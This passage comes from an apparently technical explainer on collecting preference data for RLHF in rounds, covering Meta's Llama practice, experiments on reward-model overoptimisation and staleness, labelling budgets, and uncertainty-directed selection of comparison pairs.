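For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta ran six rounds, collecting new comparisons and supervised fine-tuning data in each. Meta used DPO instead of reinforcement learning against a reward model, but still trained a reward model to select responses for supervised fine-tuning. In each round, the reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far, while DPO used only the latest batches. Both used only pairs in which annotators had rated the preferred response "better" or "significantly better".

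An old comparison can still teach a reward model to prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones. With DPO, though, a preferred response from an early checkpoint may be worse than what the policy writes now, and the rejected response may contain a mistake the policy no longer makes. The reason Meta gave was that recent comparisons are closer to what the policy writes.

Annotators could also edit the preferred response or ask the model to refine it, so some comparisons include a third response that ranks above both originals. This partly solves the problem that a policy's own samples can't include a response better than any it can write.

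Meta published no experiment comparing these choices with alternatives, such as running DPO on all the data. As with Llama 2, the prompts also became harder from round to round, so the improvement across the six rounds doesn't measure the effect of fresh comparisons.

### A controlled test over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested the loop with a simulated annotator, a 7-billion-parameter reward model whose scores also served as the measure of true quality. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models they trained had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the annotator labelled the pairs, and the team tuned a policy with 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

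They ran four rounds with eight random seeds, except in one set-up, which used four seeds. Every 300 steps, they measured true quality on 2,000 unseen prompts and plotted it against the KL divergence from the policy at the start of tuning.

The experiment compared three training sets for the reward model: all batches pooled, the newest batch alone, and a sample from all batches that was no larger than one batch. Every round restarted from the same supervised model to keep the comparison fair.

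In the first round, the average true score fell sharply and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, all three methods kept it positive even at high divergence. Pooling worked best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the newest batch alone.

The newest-batch runs give the clearest evidence on fresh responses from any of these projects. The first and fourth rounds used the same number of comparisons, annotator and starting policy, and differed mainly in which policy had written the responses. The fresh responses prevented the collapse, though this set-up had only four seeds.

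The advantage of pooling is harder to interpret. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. Each model went through its data five times, so the pooled model also trained for four times as many steps. The mixed sample, with about 250 comparisons from each round, barely beat the newest batch, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more data. No run collected 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much better four rounds are than one large batch.

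For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth whichever method they used. Average scores hid part of it. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores that the reward model and the annotator gave to the policy's responses. They rescaled both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and computed the maximum mean discrepancy,

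$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)],$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are reward model scores, $g$ and $g'$ are annotator scores, and $k$ is a function that is largest when its two inputs are equal. The measure is zero when the two distributions match. In every round it fell at first and then rose again as the policy moved further away, fastest in the first round.

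The measure can miss errors because it compares distributions of scores rather than the scores of individual responses. A reward model that ranked every response in reverse order could still get a discrepancy of zero if the scores were spread symmetrically around their average.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

Wolf and colleagues also varied which model each round's tuning started from. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable method, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. The continued policies overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to a loss of variety after such long optimisation, which leaves the policy little to explore.

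They also tried a compromise that starts each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final parameters. It improved steadily across rounds but didn't match restarting, and it couldn't fix runs that had overoptimised badly. It did better with the larger reward model, so restarting may matter less when the reward model is strong. The drawback of restarting is that every round has to repeat the progress of earlier ones.

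### What to do with old comparisons

Discarding old batches gives up a lot of data. Bai and colleagues found that reward model accuracy on helpfulness comparisons rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling added about the same amount. Pooling four equal batches doubles the data twice compared with using one, so training on the newest batch alone is better only if its freshness helps more than those two doublings. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, fresher data did not make up for the lost data.

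Pooling is therefore the sensible default for a reward model, but training time grows with each round, and labels collected under old guidelines stay in the data. A reward model that is too simple may also fail to fit old and new responses together, as the straight line did.

A team could instead keep its old reward models and combine their scores. Wolf and colleagues found that with 70M reward models, averaging either the scores or the parameters of the models from all rounds worked no better than using the latest model. With 160M models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one nearly matched pooling by the fourth round. But combining scores requires running several reward models at once during tuning. Another option is to give more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy would be likely to write, though the evidence for this so far comes from mild weights.

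### How long a round should last

A batch of comparisons loses value as the policy moves away from the model that generated its responses. The batch's age is a poor measure of whether it is stale, because a week of light tuning may change the policy less than a day of heavy tuning.

Bai and colleagues found a relation between reward and KL divergence that suggests why shorter rounds help. If the gain in reward is proportional to the square root of the divergence, reaching a given gain in four equal steps requires only a sixteenth as much divergence per step as reaching it in one. Each reward model then judges responses much closer to its training data. This assumes that every round continues from the previous policy and that the relation holds each time.

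The second assumption is doubtful. Bai and colleagues expect the relation because nobody has yet tuned the starting policy for reward, so small changes in the right direction bring large gains. But later rounds start from a policy that already has those gains. Shorter rounds also give people less time to label, write new prompts and check for regressions.

A team can measure staleness by training two reward models on the same number of comparisons, one using only older batches and the other including the newest, and testing both on held-out comparisons from the latest policy. If both models are equally accurate, the team can delay the next round. Testing one reward model on two different batches wouldn't measure staleness, because later batches contain more near-ties, which would lower accuracy even if the model were as good as ever. The test also needs enough labels, since with 1,000 comparisons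 and an accuracy of about 63%, as in Meta's held-out sets, the standard error is 1.5 points.

The pace of human labelling limits how short a round can be. Olmo 3's recipe avoids this limit because it uses rules and models, rather than people, to label pairs.

### Spreading labels over rounds

With a fixed budget, a team can label more pairs in early rounds or save more for later ones. The table shows three ways to spread 4,000 labels over four rounds, assuming the reward model trains on all of them.

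| Plan | Labels in each round | Total available in each round | Newest labels' share in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | 1,600, 1,200, 800, 400 | 1,600, 2,800, 3,600, 4,000 | 10% |
| Constant | 1,000 each | 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 | 25% |
| Increasing | 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 | 400, 1,200, 2,400, 4,000 | 40% |

A decreasing plan gives every reward model before the last one more data, while an increasing plan makes the final training set more recent.

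Yang and colleagues compared decreasing, constant and increasing budgets across rounds of DPO, using the same 8B Llama 3 model and PairRM annotator as their experiment on margins. The decreasing budget worked best, and they advise against the increasing one. Each round continued from the previous policy, so a large first round gave every later round a better starting point.

The same experiments suggest that new responses from the updated policy aren't enough. Extra rounds brought little or no improvement when Yang and colleagues labelled random pairs of these responses, but the policy kept improving from round to round when they labelled the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps.

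Meta did the opposite with Llama 2, whose last batch was 45 times the size of its first. The batches grew because of hiring and annotators' increasing speed, so their growth isn't evidence that increasing budgets train better models. But projects with human annotators have a reason to save more of their budget for later rounds, because their earliest labels may be the least reliable. New annotators make more mistakes and the guidelines are often still changing, whereas PairRM was as reliable in the first round as in the last.

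## Using the reward model's uncertainty to choose pairs

Collecting comparisons in rounds keeps the responses recent, but a team still has to decide which new responses to compare. Yang and colleagues improved their policy by labelling pairs that the policy scored almost equally. However, scores can be nearly equal either because the training data contains many similar comparisons on which people split evenly, or because it contains nothing similar and the scores are little better than a guess. A new label is much more useful in the second case, but a single score for each response can't distinguish the two.

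### Several heads on one reward model

The final layer of a reward model, which produces its score, is called a head. To estimate uncertainty, developers can attach several heads to the same network, start each with different random parameters and train them all on the same labels. This training makes the heads agree on responses like those in the data, but they still give different scores to unfamiliar responses. The spread of those scores measures the uncertainty. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) recounts that the original 2017 RLHF method chose comparisons by disagreement among several predictors, and that this made the results worse on some tasks.

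Suppose a reward model has three heads and a team has the budget to label only one of two pairs of responses about autumn leaves. The first pair contains two wordings of the same chlorophyll explanation. In the second, one response is precise but dense and the other is easy to follow but incomplete.

| Pair | Score gap under each head | Chance that the first response wins | Average chance | Variance | Expected information (bits) |
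|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 52%, 50%, 48% | 50% | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| Dense against incomplete | 2, 0, −2 | 88%, 50%, 12% | 50% | 0.097 | 0.32 |

The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so a rule that looks only at the average would treat them alike. The last column measures how much the label should reveal about which head is right. If $p_k$ is the probability under head $k$, $\bar p$ is the average over $K$ heads, and $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, then

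$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, because people disagree, even if we knew which head was right. Their difference is the expected information gain.

If the three heads start out equally credible and the annotator prefers the dense response, Bayes' rule raises the first head's credibility to 59% and lowers the third's to 8%. A label on the two wordings would leave all three heads between 32% and 35%. In practice, developers usually train every head on the new label instead of reweighting the heads, and the third head changes most because its prediction was furthest off.

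Variance takes less computation than the information formula and usually ranks pairs in a similar order. It has to be the variance of the probabilities, not of the scores, because heads can disagree about the size of a score gap and still all expect the same winner. If three heads put the gap at 2, 3 and 4, the variance of their probabilities is only 0.002. When disagreements are small, the variance is roughly $[p(1-p)]^2$ times the variance of the score gap, so the rule favours close pairs, as the information formula does, but only if the heads disagree about them. Near copies rank low because every head scores them almost identically.

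The heads can also make the same mistake, as can separate reward models trained on the same kind of data. In the length example, straight-line heads would all score length 4 above length 1, and their agreement would give no reason to compare the two. More flexible heads, $aL + bL^2$, could fit the comparisons of lengths 0 and 1 with $b$ equal to −1, 0 or 1. They would put the gap between lengths 4 and 1 at −3, 9 and 21, so the rule would pick this comparison at once. The rule can pick it only if the policy produces responses of both lengths, and sixteen samples from the starting policy include a response of length 4 on about one prompt in 125.

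### Google DeepMind's four schemes

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this rule. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. All the labels came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preferences. It scored both responses, converted the scores to a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and drew the label at random from that probability, so its labels are inconsistent on close pairs, as people's are.

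The experiments used 200,000 prompts for training, in batches of 64 with one comparison per prompt, 1,000 for choosing settings, and another 1,000 for the final evaluation. Candidate responses came from top-5 sampling. For the evaluation, each policy always chose its most probable next token, and the same simulated annotator compared the policy's response with the starting model's. The win rate is the average probability the annotator gave to preferring the policy's response.

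The four schemes differ in how often the data and the models change, and the last one also chooses its pairs.

| Scheme | Who writes the responses | Pair to label | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random samples | The reward model once, then the policy | Lowest win rates; needs more than 200,000 labels to match the best scheme at 20,000 |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | Two random samples | Both models from scratch every 400 batches, on all labels so far | Above offline, below the best scheme |
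| Online | The policy after the latest batch | Two random picks from 16 samples | Small updates to both after every batch | Above offline, below the best scheme |
| Information-directed | The policy after the latest batch | The pair of 16 samples with the highest variance | As online, plus 100 uncertainty heads | Highest; matches 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000 |

For the last scheme, the reward model has a main head, which supplies the scores for training the policy, and 100 extra heads used only to measure uncertainty. Each extra head uses two small networks. One keeps its random starting parameters throughout training, so the heads' outputs differ on every input at first, and training adjusts the other to fit the labels. The extra heads add less than 5% to the model's parameters.

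Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The heads had not yet been trained on any labels, so their disagreement reflected only how differently the network represented the two responses. The rule therefore starts out much like choosing the responses with the least similar embeddings, and comes to depend on preferences as labels arrive.

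### How much of the gain comes from choosing pairs

The more than tenfold saving is measured between the first scheme and the last, so it combines the effects of fresh responses, continual updates and the choice of pairs. Comparing the periodic scheme with the offline one comes closest to isolating the effect of fresh responses, since both train in the same way, and comparing the information-directed scheme with the online one comes closest to isolating the effect of choosing pairs. Both comparisons show a gain, but Asghari and colleagues plot the four win rates as curves and give a number only for the gap between the first and the last, so they don't state how much each part contributes. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also reads the curves as showing that the two middle schemes help but don't close the gap.

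The periodic scheme also can't improve on the offline scheme early on. Its first 400 batches contain 25,600 comparisons, all from the starting model, so the two schemes are identical at 20,000 labels.

The step from periodic to online changes more than the freshness of the data. The offline and periodic schemes train the policy on two random samples per prompt. The online schemes also use the samples that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of sixteen, and train on a second batch of prompts that needs no labels. They also add a small constant to the training signal, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the signal is

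$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon.$$

If one response in a pair has a predicted 73% chance of winning, training without the nudge $\epsilon$ pushes that response up by 0.23 and the other down by 0.23. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, the pushes would be 0.28 and −0.18, a small net push towards what the policy already writes. Without the nudge, the online policy's win rate eventually collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge.

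The comparison of the two online schemes has fewer of these problems. The information-directed reward model uses a small neural network as its main head, while the others use a linear one, but Asghari and colleagues found that the larger head didn't help the other schemes. They developed each scheme by trial and error, so unequal tuning effort could explain some of the difference. The paper also leaves out details needed to reproduce the results.

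The experiment's design also favours a method that depends on a good reward model. Unlike human annotators, the simulated annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, has fixed preferences, and both labels the data and judges the final policies.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their best scheme with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. They didn't measure this. They fitted each scheme's win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

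$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the scheme, and extended both curves. The projection goes to 5 times the number of training prompts for one scheme and 5,000 times for the other.

Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ information-directed labels grows as $n^{b_1/b_2}$, where $b_1$ belongs to the information-directed curve and $b_2$ to the offline one. The saving is sensitive to the ratio $b_1/b_2$. If the saving is exactly tenfold at 20,000 labels, a thousandfold saving at a million requires a ratio of about 2.2. A ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230-fold, and 2.5 about 3,500-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. If the offline policy levelled off at a lower win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up, and if the information-directed policy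 levelled off first, the saving would eventually shrink.

### Choosing every pair before any labels arrive

The information-directed scheme needs labels to come back continually. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, instead choose the whole dataset in advance. Like the information formula, their method treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, which in practice could be a language model's internal representation of the response. With $d$ again the difference between the two responses' features, let $s(d)$ be the share of the labels that a pair receives. Their method looks for the shares that minimise

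$$g(s) = \max_{d}\; d^\top V(s)^{-1} d, \qquad V(s) = \sum_{d} s(d)\, d d^\top.$$

The quantity inside the maximum is proportional to the variance of a pair's estimated score gap, so the design minimises the uncertainty about the least certain pair.

For example, suppose that 990 of 1,000 candidate pairs differ by one unit in accuracy alone and the other 10 differ by one unit in clarity alone. Random choice gives clarity 1% of the labels, and the largest value of $d^\top V^{-1} d$ is 100. The optimal design gives each feature half of the labels, which reduces the maximum to 2. But the uncertainty about accuracy roughly doubles, and annotators must judge the ten clarity pairs many times.

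This method needs no early labels because it ignores the factor $p(1-p)$ in the information formula. Scheid and colleagues assume that score gaps never exceed 2, so $p(1-p)$ stays between 0.105 and 0.25 and leaving it out has little effect. With larger gaps, such a design could use many labels on pairs whose winner is obvious. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* bases its design on near-ties instead, and its guarantee on the number of labels depends on the particular problem.

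Scheid and colleagues prove that the reward model's best pick falls short of the truly best candidate by at most an amount that scales as $m/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the number of features and $T$ is the number of labels. They also prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. However, the constants in the two results differ by a factor of more than 10,000. With 1,000 features, the upper bound on the shortfall drops below the largest possible shortfall only after more than 200 million labels. The results support spreading labels over the directions in which responses differ, but they can't be used to predict how many labels a real project would save.

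### Which uncertainty matters to the policy

A reward model can be uncertain about comparisons that make no difference to the policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses algorithms that explore by optimism, meaning that they favour responses that could still turn out to be good given the labels so far. It shows that these algorithms can keep choosing comparisons that do not help to improve the policy.

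In Li and Yan's first example, one response is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. An algorithm called VPO samples both sides of each comparison from its current policy. It is optimistic about gains over a fixed comparison policy, which in this example mostly produces the good response. With probability 4/9, the first comparison leaves out the good response. The most optimistic reading of the data is then that the poor responses are far better than the good one, so the next policy produces almost only poor responses and the next comparison almost certainly leaves out the good one again. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays well short of the best one for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest allowed score. If $r_{\max}$ is ten times $\beta$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

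One correction is to draw one of the two responses from the starting model, as two other algorithms do. This fails if the starting model nearly always writes something bad, because two better responses will both beat it almost every time and the labels won't show which of them is best. Li and Yan therefore compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the standard of comparison rises during training. Meta's sampling from both the newest and the previous version of Llama 2 looks similar, although Meta did it to catch regressions.

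Their guarantee limits the total shortfall over $T$ rounds to the order of $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is $\sqrt{T}$ when $\beta$ is 0 and close to it for the small values of $\beta$ common in practice. Earlier guarantees also had $\sqrt{T}$, but multiplied by terms that grow exponentially with $r_{\max}/\beta$. The new bound covers a single prompt, treats each response as a separate option, and grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options. A language model can write so many responses that the bound is too large to be useful in practice. The examples apply to language models better than the formula does, since they show that a label reduces only the uncertainty between the two responses it compares.

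### Smaller experiments with mixed results

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same DeepMind group, tuned only the reward model and left the language model fixed. Its best method was double Thompson sampling, which draws two heads at random and compares the response that each scores highest. This method reached high performance with far fewer comparisons than the alternatives. The quality of the uncertainty estimate and the selection rule both affected the results. Asghari and colleagues estimate that methods in the earlier literature cut the number of comparisons by a factor of two to five.

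Cercola and colleagues estimate uncertainty without extra heads. They train the reward model normally, then use the Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the last layer's parameters move away from their best values. A parameter is uncertain if changing it a lot barely worsens the fit to the labels. The last layer has only about 512 parameters, so the calculation can be done exactly. They use a sampled score to choose the first response in each pair. The second is either another strong candidate, the response whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain, or one chosen by a mixture of the two criteria.

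Cercola and colleagues tested this with 70-million-parameter models and PairRM as the annotator. After 1,400 labels, reward model accuracy averaged 59.7% over three runs for the best mixture and 56.1% for random pairs. After 3,500 labels, in a single run, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. The 63.5% came from pairing strong candidates, while choosing the second response purely for its uncertainty gave 58.7%. The random baseline was less accurate with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests considerable noise between runs. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not evaluate the tuned policy.

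Weak starting models may exaggerate such gains. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, concludes that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with models already tuned for reward modelling instead of general pretrained ones. A better starting model might reduce the advantage of chosen pairs over random ones, because fewer of the labels would be teaching it basic things.

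The approach also suits DPO less well, since DPO has no separate reward model to attach heads to. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists using reward uncertainty without an explicit reward estimate as an open challenge. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy online without a reward model. Their best result beat offline RLHF but fell well short of their online scheme. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random pairs with an active rule in online DPO under equal labelling budgets and found random pairs hard to beat. The rule first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap between the policy's implicit scores. Yang and colleagues had found that pairs with large predicted gaps trained a worse policy than random ones, so the result may reflect that rule more than the use of uncertainty in general.

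### Delay and cost with human annotators

Scheid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to wait for a person to label each pair before choosing the next, so they propose choosing pairs in batches. The possible batch size depends on the workforce. The information-directed scheme reached 20,000 labels in about 313 batches of 64. If 64 annotators worked at the same time and took five minutes per comparison, the labelling would take 26 hours, plus the time to update the models and sample new responses between batches. If a vendor delivered labels once a week, the same number of updates would take six years.

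When labels are delivered weekly, the heads are used to choose thousands of pairs before being trained on any of them. Many of those pairs may then test the same preference, such as whether people prefer bulleted lists. Choosing only one pair per prompt limits this repetition, as does an optimal design, which takes into account the pairs already chosen.

Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute if done often. Over seven periods of 400 batches, the periodic scheme trains its reward model on 400 batches, then 800, and so on up to 2,800. The total is 11,200, four times as many as training once on all the data. Retraining after every batch would take 1,400 times the work of training once, so the online schemes make small updates instead. Those updates can be risky, since Wolf and colleagues' continued policies overoptimised and never recovered. The nudge is meant to prevent this, but it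 has been tested only with simulated labels.

Inconsistent labelling can also look like a gap in the data. If two annotators apply the guidelines differently, or the guidelines change halfway through, heads trained on the conflicting labels may remain uncertain about those pairs, so the scheme keeps selecting them. The chosen pairs may also take longer to judge, so a team should compare schemes by hours of labelling as well as by number of labels.

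### Whether chosen pairs remain useful for another reward model

A preference dataset often outlives the model it was collected for. Pairs chosen for their information reflect one reward model's uncertainty, and a later model with a different architecture may be uncertain about other things. In the optimal-design example, all the labels go to accuracy and clarity. If the next model's features also capture tone, and the chosen pairs don't differ in tone, the dataset contains no evidence about it. A random sample of what the policy wrote would probably have contained some. Scheid and colleagues leave open whether the best selection depends on the choice of features.

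The choice of pairs also matters if the new model is too simple to fit people's preferences. In the length example, the straight line changed direction when the pairs changed, so pairs chosen for one reward model could lead a simpler one to score ordinary responses inaccurately.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses uncertainty to build a preference dataset. Its rules for choosing pairs use the highest probability that one response beats another, given how uncertain the reward model is. Asghari and colleagues didn't train a second reward model on the pairs their model's heads had chosen, so their saving applies to the model that chose them. A team that expects to reuse its data could spend part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, on random pairs. These would also serve as a fair test set, because accuracy on chosen pairs understates how well a reward model does on ordinary ones.
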